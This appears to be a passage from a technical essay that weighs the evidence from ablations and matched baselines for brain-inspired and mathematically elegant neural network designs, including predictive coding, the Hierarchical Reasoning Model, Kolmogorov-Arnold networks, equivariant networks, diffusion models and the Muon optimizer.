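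*Feedback alignment* sends errors backwards through fixed random weights B instead of the transposed forward weights Wᵀ that backpropagation uses. The network can still learn because the forward weights adapt to the random ones. Suppose a hidden unit's input is always 1, and its incoming weight v and outgoing weight w both start at 0. The output error e reaches the unit as b·e, where b is its random feedback weight. Ignoring the learning rate, v and the unit's activity both become b·e. The next change to w is the activity times the error, or roughly b·e². Since e² is never negative, w moves towards the sign of b, and the random feedback starts to push v in the same direction as backpropagation would.

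*Forward-forward*, which Hinton proposed in 2022, has no backward pass. Each layer learns to produce high "goodness", the sum of its squared activities, for real data and low goodness for fake data. To train a digit classifier, the program writes a label into each image and treats images with wrong labels as fake. Each layer scales its activities to length 1 before passing them on, so a layer with activities (3, 4) has a goodness of 25 but passes on (0.6, 0.8). Otherwise the next layer could tell real data from fake by the length of its input alone. Hinton reported an error of about 1.4% on MNIST and results a few percentage points worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10. He thought the method was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power isn't scarce.

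*Predictive coding* began as a theory of the visual cortex, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. The machine learning version usually reverses this, so predictions run from input to output as in an ordinary network. Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, write its energy in roughly this form:

E = ½(y − output)² + ½ Σ (h − prediction of h)²

Here y is the correct answer and h is a hidden layer's activity. The network first adjusts the activities to lower E, with each layer using information only from its neighbours, and then adjusts the weights.

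Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, connected in sequence by two weights of 0.5. The input is 1 and the correct output is 1. An ordinary pass gives the hidden unit a value of 0.5 and the output a value of 0.25, and backpropagation raises both weights in proportion to 0.375. Predictive coding first moves the hidden unit to 0.8, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors at the hidden unit and the output. The remaining errors are 0.3 at the hidden unit and 0.6 at the output, so the first weight rises in proportion to 0.3 and the second in proportion to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two methods therefore change the weights in similar but not identical directions.

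### Catching up with backpropagation

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton, is the best-known early test. It covered feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation, which sends back a desired activity for each layer instead of an error. On MNIST, the rules did nearly as well as backpropagation. On ImageNet, the top prediction was wrong for about 93% of images with feedback alignment, compared with about 71% with backpropagation in the same kind of network, and target propagation had an even higher error rate.

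Some of that gap was specific to particular learning rules. Etter reports that networks whose feedback weights share only the sign of the forward weights have approached backpropagation on ImageNet in some cases. But the general concern remained, and predictive coding, which Bartunov and colleagues didn't test, had its own problems in deep networks. *Predictive Coding* (2022), a survey, suggested that such algorithms could "advance beyond current deep learning technologies", so the method's performance in deep networks is a proper test of a forecast.

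In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers. They kept signals from vanishing or exploding between layers by using a scaling method that other researchers had developed for backpropagation. The networks reached about 98% on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. These are easy tests, and the networks were fairly wide. A theory in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) helps explain why width matters. In this theory, with suitable scaling, predictive coding's updates approach those of backpropagation when a network is much wider than it is deep.

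Seely and Gould got closer in narrow networks with a method called PC-ALM. Each layer keeps a running total of its prediction errors, and this total pushes the layer's activity back towards its ordinary value. In the example above, h returns to 0.5 and the running total settles at 0.375, the same signal backpropagation would have sent. The match is exact only in linear networks that have fully settled, but on Fashion-MNIST PC-ALM equalled backpropagation at depths up to 128.

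Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, looked at the wiring instead. If each unit can talk only to its neighbours, news of an error needs at least 127 steps to reach the start of a chain of 128 layers, whatever the learning rule. They folded a chain of 256 layers into a 16 by 16 grid and added shortcuts between neighbouring squares, so that no layer was more than 18 steps from the output. They also compared several earlier methods on chains with 128 layers of 128 units, which gives the first three rows of this table:

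| Method | Depth | Test | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 128 | MNIST, one pass through the data | 9.9% | 93.4% |
| μPC | 128 | MNIST, one pass | 84.1% | 93.4% |
| PC-ALM | 128 | MNIST, one pass | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| SpatialPC | 256, with shortcuts | MNIST, 20 passes | 97.64% | 97.55% |
| Kerjan and colleagues | 10 | ImageNet, correct answer in top five | 86.8% | 87.8% |
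| Circular network | A loop of two layers | CIFAR-10 | 91.4% or 93.5% | 91.8% |

The tie makes SpatialPC look better than it is, because the baseline was a plain chain of 128 layers, a poor design for recognising digits, and lacked SpatialPC's shortcuts. Both networks made more than 230 errors, while the best standard network before dropout made 160. Each SpatialPC update also takes 32 times as much arithmetic as one ordinary sweep through the grid.

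The most impressive result on the list comes from *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026). Earlier predictive coding networks usually forced the output to equal the correct answer and let the disturbance spread. Kerjan and colleagues instead nudged the output very slightly towards the answer, then very slightly away from it, and learned from the difference between the two settled states. The new method made little difference on CIFAR-100 but a large one on a shrunken version of ImageNet. On full-sized ImageNet, their network came within about one percentage point of backpropagation, with the same architecture and the shared settings tuned first, and it beat AlexNet. Their method is less biologically appealing than the standard one, because the brain would have to compare two states of the same network. Kerjan and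 colleagues also say it is unclear whether predictive coding would run efficiently on special hardware.

The circular network in the last row avoids long chains. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, joined a few layers into a loop and let activity circulate until it settled, so that extra time replaced extra layers. The network's two scores come from two ways of reading its output, and the baseline is a looped network trained with exact gradients. Salvatori and Forasassi credit the improvement to the looped architecture rather than the learning rule.

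They also trained a small looped transformer of 8.7 million weights on 48 million tokens. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, was 110.8 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 112.6 for the same model trained with exact gradients. This comparison is a fair test of the learning rule, but it doesn't show how either model would compare with an ordinary transformer. Each training step on the Wikipedia text needed 400 rounds of an inner calculation.

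So the gap that Bartunov and colleagues found has shrunk a great deal, and their 2018 results weren't proof that local rules can't handle ImageNet. But nearly all the progress came from making the updates more like backpropagation's. PC-ALM even drops the step of settling on new activities before learning, which some researchers consider predictive coding's main advantage. None of these results shows a clear gain from the learning rule itself, and leading models are still trained with backpropagation. A local rule could still be valuable on analog chips, where sending errors back through the whole machine is awkward.

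### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released by the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence in June 2025, has the fullest set of ablations of any brain-inspired architecture. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) named three principles they took from the brain: areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and signals loop back repeatedly so that the brain can refine its answers.

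HRM has two small recurrent networks. The low-level network L updates its state at every step, using the input and the current state of the high-level network H. After several steps, H updates once using L's result, which gives L a new context. With two steps per cycle and two cycles, the order is L, L, H, L, L, H. An outer loop then feeds the final state back in and repeats the process, scoring the answer after each pass, until the model halts.

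Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM had only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks, but they reported a score of 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. (A preview of the larger o3 had already scored 76% to 88% on a different set of these puzzles, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025).)

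The organisation that runs the benchmark checked the claim in August 2025. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from about 41% on the public set was larger than usual but too small to suggest that HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles. The team then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on the public puzzles |
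|---|---|
| Replace H and L with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM, with no tuning |
| The same replacement, with a single outer loop | No difference |
| Train with two outer loops instead of one | Up 13 points |
| Train with eight outer loops instead of one | Score doubles |
| Leave out all training tasks except the 400 being tested | Down from 41% to 31% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4 points of the best score |

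The hierarchy HRM is named for therefore contributed little. Even its 5-point advantage may come partly from using more compute than a transformer with the same number of weights. Most of the gains came from the outer loop, mainly from using it in training. A model trained with many loops scored over 15 points higher than one trained without them, even when both got only one pass at test time.

The last two rows concern how HRM learns the puzzles. It trains on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, in many rotated, flipped or recoloured versions, and learns a separate identifying code for each puzzle. At test time it receives the code and the new grid but not the examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. ARC Prize compares this to writing a small program for each puzzle into the weights. The method is clever but far from the general-purpose reasoning Wang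 and colleagues hoped for.

In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) got better results than HRM with a much simpler model. It replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model, and dropped the biological rationale. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 awards. This wasn't a clean ablation, because several things changed at once. The model still has a high-level and a low-level state and updates them in outer and inner loops (*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, 2026), but it uses one network for both instead of a separate network for each.

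Later tests of the smaller model found many of the same causes for its performance. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle accounts for 10.75 points of its score, and replacing a puzzle's code with a blank or random one reduces accuracy to zero. The model reaches most of its accuracy after the first step of recursion, which fits ARC Prize's finding that the loop matters more in training than in use.

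Salvatori and Forasassi added a similar outer loop to their circular network for Sudoku. At each stage the network received its previous answer and revised it. With one attempt per puzzle, the new network solved 85.7% of hard puzzles, up from 68.2%, with a tenth as many weights. Their headline figure of 99.3% requires solving 1,024 relabelled versions of each puzzle and keeping the most confident answer. Feeding an answer back for correction now seems to help in three rather different systems, only one of which has separate slow and fast networks.

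### Long programmes modelled on a cortex and a worm

A single ablation can look like an unfair test of an idea that needs years of development, but Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot, has spent years developing one. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build AI from a theory of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Its first system, hierarchical temporal memory, learned sequences with sparse activity and local rules. It proved useful mainly for spotting anomalies in streams of data such as server loads, and scored well on a benchmark that Numenta had built. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that several popular anomaly benchmarks, including Numenta's, had too many labelling errors and other flaws to support comparisons between methods. Numenta later worked on making ordinary networks, including transformers, run faster.

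Hawkins's later theory holds that each of the neocortex's many columns learns complete models of objects, and that the columns vote on what they are sensing. The Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit spun out of Numenta, is building a system called Monty based on this theory. Monty moves a sensor over an object and records which features are at which locations, much as capsules were meant to track the positions of parts. Its developers report that it learns household objects from little data, without forgetting earlier ones. The tests were small and simulated, and Monty always has its sensor's position, which an ordinary image classifier lacks. After two decades, Hawkins's research programme has produced no part of a leading model, but Monty is too new to count as a failure.

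Liquid networks came from a much smaller nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and their signals vary smoothly instead of consisting mainly of spikes. Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and colleagues modelled a unit's state x in *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020) as

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA,

where f depends on the input and the current state, and A is a constant. The unit responds over a time of 1/(1/τ + f). With τ = 1 that is 1 when f = 0 but 0.25 when f = 3, so a strong input makes the unit react four times as fast. In 2020 the group trained a controller with just 19 such neurons, fed by a small convolutional network, to keep a car in its lane.

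Hasani, Lechner and two colleagues founded Liquid AI in 2023 to commercialise this research. The company designed its LFM2 language models using an automated search that compared candidates on quality and on speed and memory use on real phones and laptops. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the chosen design as a stack of gated short convolutions plus a few layers of ordinary attention. The convolutions mix each token with its near neighbours, and the gates multiply signals by amounts that depend on the input.

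Liquid AI traces those gates back to its liquid networks, and the two are similar. But recurrent networks have had input-dependent gates since the 1990s, and the newer design no longer uses the equation modelled on the worm. Liquid AI's researchers had the best reasons to keep the biological design, but they chose a different one based on measurements. Liquid networks still have a niche in small controllers.

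### A front end copied from the visual cortex

The best evidence for copying the brain concerns robustness. An attacker can make a network misclassify an image with changes too small for people to notice. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of several convolutional networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, or V1. The model had filters for edges and stripes, with sizes and angles chosen to match recordings from monkeys. After the filters came simulated simple and complex cells, and random noise like that of real neurons.

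In one standard network, accuracy on attacked images rose from about 16% to 51%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 76% to 72%. Accuracy on images with blur, snow or other everyday damage rose only about a point. Training on attacked images gave similar protection without a brain-inspired design, but reduced accuracy on ordinary images more. Ablations showed that much of the protection depended on the noise, and adding noise is a standard engineering technique.

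In 2023 Marques, one of the original designers of the V1 front end, and two other colleagues tested whether the details of V1 matter or whether any reasonable bank of filters would do. They compared filters whose properties followed the distribution found in monkeys with filters in which the same properties were spread evenly. The biological version did 8.7% better, in relative terms, on damaged images. This is one of the few cases in which copying a fine detail of the brain beat a fair alternative. But the effect is modest, and leading vision models don't use such a front end.

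### What an ablation can show about inspiration

The V1 experiment is more informative than most because it replaced the biological filters with non-biological ones. Removing the filters would only have confirmed that a network needs filters. Likewise, ARC Prize learned more by replacing HRM with a transformer than it could have by deleting one of HRM's two networks.

Replacing a component, even with a good substitute, can test whether it helps but can't establish where the idea for it came from. Wang and colleagues listed looping signals among HRM's three principles and cited brain rhythms as the inspiration for scoring the answer after every pass. Neuroscience could therefore get some credit for HRM's outer loop, the component that worked. But the Universal Transformer had combined a similar loop with a learned stopping rule in 2018, so finding the idea didn't require neuroscience. A fair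 summary is that the looping signals helped HRM, while its other two principles, the hierarchy and the separate speeds, made little difference.

Ablations also don't measure an idea's effect on other researchers. Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model by simplifying HRM, and might not have built it if Wang and colleagues hadn't believed their account of how the brain works. A wrong rationale can lead people to a good design, provided someone later tests which parts improve performance.

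## Controlled tests of mathematically elegant designs

Ablations and matched baselines can also test elegance, but elegance has to be defined first. Researchers have used the word for a training problem with a single best solution, a symmetry built into a network, a theorem behind the design, or a method with few components. A design can have one of these qualities without the others. As before, the relevant appeal is the one that supporters described before they knew the outcome.

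### Support vector machines

In the 1990s the most admired rival to the neural network was the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed at Bell Labs. In its basic form it separates two classes of examples with a flat boundary. Many boundaries may do this equally well on the training data, and the machine chooses the one with the widest margin, an empty strip between the classes. If each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, training finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

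½|w|² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The margin is 2/|w| wide, so smaller weights make it wider. The sum penalises examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, and C sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a negative example lies at 1 on a line and two positive ones lie at 3 and 5. With a large C, the solution is w = 1 and b = −2, which puts the boundary at 2 and the edges of the margin at 1 and 3. Moving the example at 5 to 50 doesn't change the solution, because only the examples at the edges, called support vectors, affect it.

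Training a support vector machine means minimising a convex, or bowl-shaped, function, so it can't get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest one. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the result depends on the random starting weights. In a widely read 1998 tutorial, Christopher Burges wrote that this guarantee and the simple geometry set support vector machines apart from neural networks. They could also draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that compares two examples as if the machine had first computed many extra features for each.

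In March 1995 Vapnik went further and bet his colleague Larry Jackel a fancy dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. He lost, although for much of that time most of the field behaved as if he would win. The field's preference for support vector machines was based on evidence as well as taste. By 2002 a support vector machine had an error rate of 0.56% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, slightly better than the 0.7% of Yann LeCun's best convolutional network from 1998.

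The ImageNet contest gave strong evidence against support vector machines for image recognition. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used them with hand-designed features. AlexNet, which learned its own features, won in 2012. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A support vector machine with a fixed kernel can't learn new features. It also scales badly, because it may have to compare every pair of training examples, and ImageNet's 1.2 million images make over 700 billion pairs. Convexity guaranteed only that the training problem's best solution could be found, and that solution could still be bad at recognising a cat.

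### The alchemy exchange

In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht found a way around the scaling problem by replacing the kernel with a set of random features, so that computation grew only in proportion to the number of examples. Their paper won an award at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2017, and Rahimi used the acceptance speech to attack the culture around deep learning. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said, according to Synced (2017), meaning that researchers relied on tricks that worked but nobody understood. A follow-up post, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), explained that the word was meant to describe a methodology that produces practical results, not to insult.

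LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also blamed the same attitude for leading researchers to abandon neural networks for years in favor of convex methods with guarantees, despite good evidence that neural networks worked. He compared this to searching for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

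LeCun's history is broadly right, and it counts against elegance, though he wasn't neutral, having spent those years on the losing side. A researcher in 2000 with a small dataset and a slow computer also had good reason to choose a support vector machine. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, didn't defend elegance either. He answered that "Math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments, which in effect means more ablations, and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn why things work.

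### Symmetry built into the network

A network f is equivariant to a group of transformations if, for every transformation g in the group and every input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Suppose a spring ties a ball to the origin. When the ball is at (2, 0), the force on it is (−2, 0). If the whole scene is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, the ball is at (0, 2) and the force is (0, −2). A rotation-equivariant network that gets the first case right must also get the second right, because its design forces the output to rotate with the input. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Its developers can help by adding randomly rotated copies of the training data, a form of data augmentation.

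Convolution is equivariant to shifts, and in 2021 Michael Bronstein and three colleagues proposed extending this principle to the rest of deep learning. Inspired by Felix Klein's 1872 programme of classifying geometries by their symmetries, their *Geometric Deep Learning* derived several kinds of network from symmetry. The elegance heuristic predicts that such networks will succeed, whereas the bitter lesson implies that they will fall behind in the long run.

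Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested them on a problem with exact symmetries, predicting how three to ten solid objects will move as they fall and collide. They compared a transformer with an equivariant version of it that they had designed themselves the year before, using budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The best loss L at each budget C followed

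ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236.

The equivariant network had about half the loss throughout. By the first formula, an ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times the compute to halve its loss, so the built-in symmetry saved a lot of compute. The fitted gap narrows from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations if the formulas held that far. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the gap may not be narrowing at all.

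Two other results favour the ordinary network. When training data was scarce and the networks saw the same examples thousands of times, data augmentation made the ordinary transformer as good as the equivariant one. Brehmer and colleagues also measured compute in theoretical operations rather than training time. Two models with the same operation count could differ by up to ten times in training time, and the equivariant code used the processors less efficiently. Much of the 13-fold advantage could disappear in practice unless engineers improve that code.

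AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from Google DeepMind, moved away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2 used a form of attention whose results didn't depend on how the protein was turned. AlphaFold 3, which came out in May 2024, dropped it and learned from randomly rotated structures instead, which its developers said was to simplify the architecture. *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, a paper on the shapes of small molecules, took the same approach. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than earlier systems on many tasks, but its developers changed so many things at once that we can't tell from its success what effect removing the symmetry had.

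Later work on forces between atoms supports elegant designs. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry* (2025) found that the errors of equivariant networks fell faster with scale than those of ordinary networks, the opposite of what one would expect from the bitter lesson. Equivariant networks are well established in physics and chemistry, where the symmetries are exact, but language has no comparable symmetry to exploit.

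### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold showed that addition is, in a sense, the only function of several variables that anyone needs. Any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can take the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, p runs from 1 to n, and each Φ and φ is a function of a single number. Multiplication, for example, is xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which uses only sums and functions of one number. For 3 and 5 this gives 16 − 1 = 15.

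In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem into a network design. A KAN replaces each connection weight of an ordinary network with an adjustable curve, and its units only add up their inputs. The curves are splines, which are pieces of polynomial joined smoothly. Liu and colleagues mentioned the design's "elegant mathematical interpretation" and promised better accuracy, networks that people could interpret, and faster scaling.

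The theorem supports the network less than the name suggests. Its functions of one variable can be so jagged that no network could learn them, so researchers had long dismissed it as useless for machine learning. Liu and colleagues addressed this by stacking more layers, but they acknowledged that they knew of no version of the theorem for deeper networks. They proved that, if a smooth deep representation exists, the error falls as the fourth power of the number of pieces in each cubic spline, however many variables there are. Usually, nobody can tell in advance whether such a representation exists.

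A KAN's connections are also expensive. With cubic splines of five pieces, each needs 11 adjustable numbers instead of one and, by the formulas in Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, about 262 arithmetic operations instead of two. Yu and colleagues therefore compared the two designs at equal numbers of weights and then at equal compute:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 general machine learning datasets | Ordinary network better on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
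| 8 image datasets | Ordinary network better on all |
| 2 audio datasets | Ordinary network better on both |
| 2 text datasets | Ordinary network better on 1, no clear winner on the other |
| 8 mathematical formulas, equal weights | KAN better on 7 |
| 8 mathematical formulas, equal compute | KAN better on 2, worse on 1, about equal on 5 |

Ordinary networks with spline activations matched or beat KANs on every formula. KANs' earlier advantage therefore came from the splines, a standard tool for drawing smooth curves, rather than the arrangement the theorem suggested. KANs also forgot more. After learning three groups of digits one after another, they got every digit in the first two groups wrong, while the ordinary networks still recognised at least half of them.

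Later comparisons are less one-sided. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate on 9 of 12 structured datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the ordinary network was slightly but consistently better, though the best KAN was much smaller. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) may explain why such studies disagree. On its physics problem, a KAN clearly beat an ordinary network with default settings, but tuning the ordinary network and changing its activation function removed most of the gap. Which network did better after that depended on whether training was measured in passes through the data or in seconds.

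KANs belong in the niche category. Liu and colleagues themselves narrowed their claim that KANs outperform ordinary networks, adding "on small-scale AI + Science tasks" in a revision of the abstract.

### Many transformer modifications at once

Famous cases can't show how often an elegant idea fails. Testing many published ideas in the same way is more informative. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) did this with more than 40 changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They made each change to the same model of 223 million weights, kept either the number of weights or the compute roughly constant, and measured how well the model predicted text and performed on several language tasks.

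Most of the changes Narang and colleagues tested made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small adjustments, changes that added weights or slowed the model down, and ideas first developed in the same code the team was using. This last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the code. The team also kept the settings fixed, which could have been unfair to designs that needed different ones. To check, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly, and nearly all of them still did badly. Sharing weights between layers generally hurt performance, so having fewer distinct parts didn't necessarily make a design better.

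Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes in a model of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no difference larger than this variation. With 19 tests, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 62%. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained statistically significant, and a model with one of them broke down in all three attempts to train it with 3 billion weights. The other change, Softpick, sets below-average attention weights to zero.

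Zhao and colleagues may be a little too pessimistic. They trained seven of the more promising changes to completion at 3 billion weights, including several that had failed the correction, and all seven beat the unmodified model by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But they trained the unmodified model only once at that size, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they are. They also did not tune each model separately, and their simplified version of one design may not represent it fairly.

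Two of the 19 ideas produced confirmed gains, which is close to the 10% success rate in the invented field used earlier to explain likelihood ratios. The true base rate is probably lower, because somebody had already thought each idea on these lists was good enough to publish. Neither team sorted the ideas by elegance, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the lists.

### Gated activations

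Narang and colleagues confirmed one improvement that came with no theory at all. Inside each transformer layer, a small ordinary network processes each word separately. A gated version computes two sets of numbers from the same input and multiplies them together:

output = F₁(x) × σ(F₂(x)),

where F₁ and F₂ are learned weighted sums and σ is an activation function. If σ(F₂(x)) is near zero, the gate closes and the signal from F₁ disappears.

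Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, tested several versions of the gated linear unit (GLU) in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). One raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 72.8 to 74.0. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Narang and colleagues, who included Shazeer, found that two of the versions improved text prediction, fine-tuning and translation without slowing the model. By 2026 one of these versions, SwiGLU, was so common that Zhao and colleagues treated it as part of the standard transformer.

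There was some reason to try gates, since earlier researchers had used them to help gradients pass through deep networks. But Shazeer chose among the versions based on results alone. Gates have now brought six years of gains, yet the theoretical reasons for their success are still poorly understood, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which proposes its own explanation.

### Diffusion models

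The best case for elegance comes from image generation. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed an idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Their method adds noise to an image in small steps until no trace of the original is left, much as ink spreads through water, and trains a model to reverse each step. They argued that this made the model both flexible and mathematically tractable, which earlier methods had struggled to achieve. The first pictures were poor, and the idea attracted little attention for several years.

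In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel got it to work well. Training adds random noise to an image,

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

and asks the network to guess the noise. If a = 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 with noise of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. A network that correctly guesses −1 can recover the pixel as (−0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

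The loss derived from the theory weighted the squared error differently at each noise level. Ho and colleagues tried weighting it equally at every level, and their image-quality score improved from 13.5 to 3.2 (lower is better). The simpler loss was slightly worse at assigning high probability to real images, which was the task the theory addressed. *Cold Diffusion* (2022) also challenged the physical picture by generating images with networks that reversed blurring and other changes involving no random noise, although the quality was lower.

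Diffusion's main rival was the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to spot the fakes. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol reported that diffusion scored 4.59 on ImageNet pictures, against 6.95 for the best-known adversarial network, where lower is better. But diffusion models have often been larger than their rivals and trained for longer. When Denis Kuznedelev and colleagues matched the architecture, data and compute in 2024, on the narrower task of sharpening low-resolution images, the adversarial network did as well or better. Leading image and video generators use diffusion, and its stable training makes it easier to scale, but there is less controlled evidence for it than its popularity suggests.

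### Muon

Muon has had much more thorough testing. Most optimizers treat a layer's weights as a long list of separate numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats them as a matrix that acts on the layer's input. The running average of recent gradients is also a matrix, M, and any matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of M along each one. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and uses UVᵀ as the update, so a few dominant directions can't crowd out the rest.

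Bernstein and Newhouse's *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* starts from an old principle that a gradient is a different kind of mathematical object from the weights, so an optimizer should convert the gradient before subtracting it from them. If the conversion accounts for how much a change in the weight matrix could alter the layer's output, the result is UVᵀ. The paper appeared before the makers of leading models adopted Muon, so it counts as a forecast in favour of elegance.

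Computing U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales M down to a standard size and repeats one formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X.

If M has strengths of 0.995 and 0.1, they come out at about 0.70 and 0.71, although the theory calls for both to be 1. Muon's designers chose the odd-looking coefficients because they raise small strengths quickly, and the error seems to do little harm.

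The optimizer studies by Wen and by Qiu, discussed earlier, found speedups of 1.1 to 1.4 times from methods of this kind for models of just over a billion weights. Newer results mostly fall in that range. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found a speedup of about 10% for Muon alone at 1.2 billion weights, and 20% to 30% with a further change that controls the size of the weight matrices. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 72 billion weights at NVIDIA and found that Muon consistently beat AdamW.

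Those comparisons mostly measure the amount of training text used, not the time taken. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 settings for both Muon and AdamW on very small models. Muon had the lower loss in all 20 paired runs on equal data. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did 3% to 7% better on language because Muon's calculations took more than half the training time. These calculations take a much smaller share of the time in large models with better code. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, Muon is becoming the optimizer of choice for leading language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

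Muon's success supports the broad idea of treating weights as matrices better than it supports the particular theory behind Muon. Wen and colleagues found that three matrix optimizers with quite different rules, including Muon and SOAP, were all about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million weights. In the NVIDIA tests, a version of SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon.

### Simple methods and beautiful theories

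Simplicity and beautiful theory did not go together in these cases, though people often praise them together. The table also includes RMS normalisation, one of the small changes that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests. Like the older method, it keeps a layer's signals at a steady size, but it does not subtract their average, a step that Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich had argued in 2019 was unnecessary.

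| Design | Theory behind its appeal | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | A single best solution | Simple, but costly on large datasets | Once useful, mostly replaced |
| Equivariant network | Symmetry | More complex than an ordinary network | Useful in a niche |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | A representation theorem | More complex than an ordinary network | Useful in a niche |
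| Universal Transformer | Little | Few parts, but about four times the compute | Not adopted |
| RMS normalisation | Little | Simpler than the method it replaced | In use in leading models |
| Gated activation | None | One extra multiplication | In use in leading models |
| Diffusion | Reversing a physical process | Simple since 2020 | In use in leading models |
| Muon | Duality | A short formula, repeated five times | In use in leading models |

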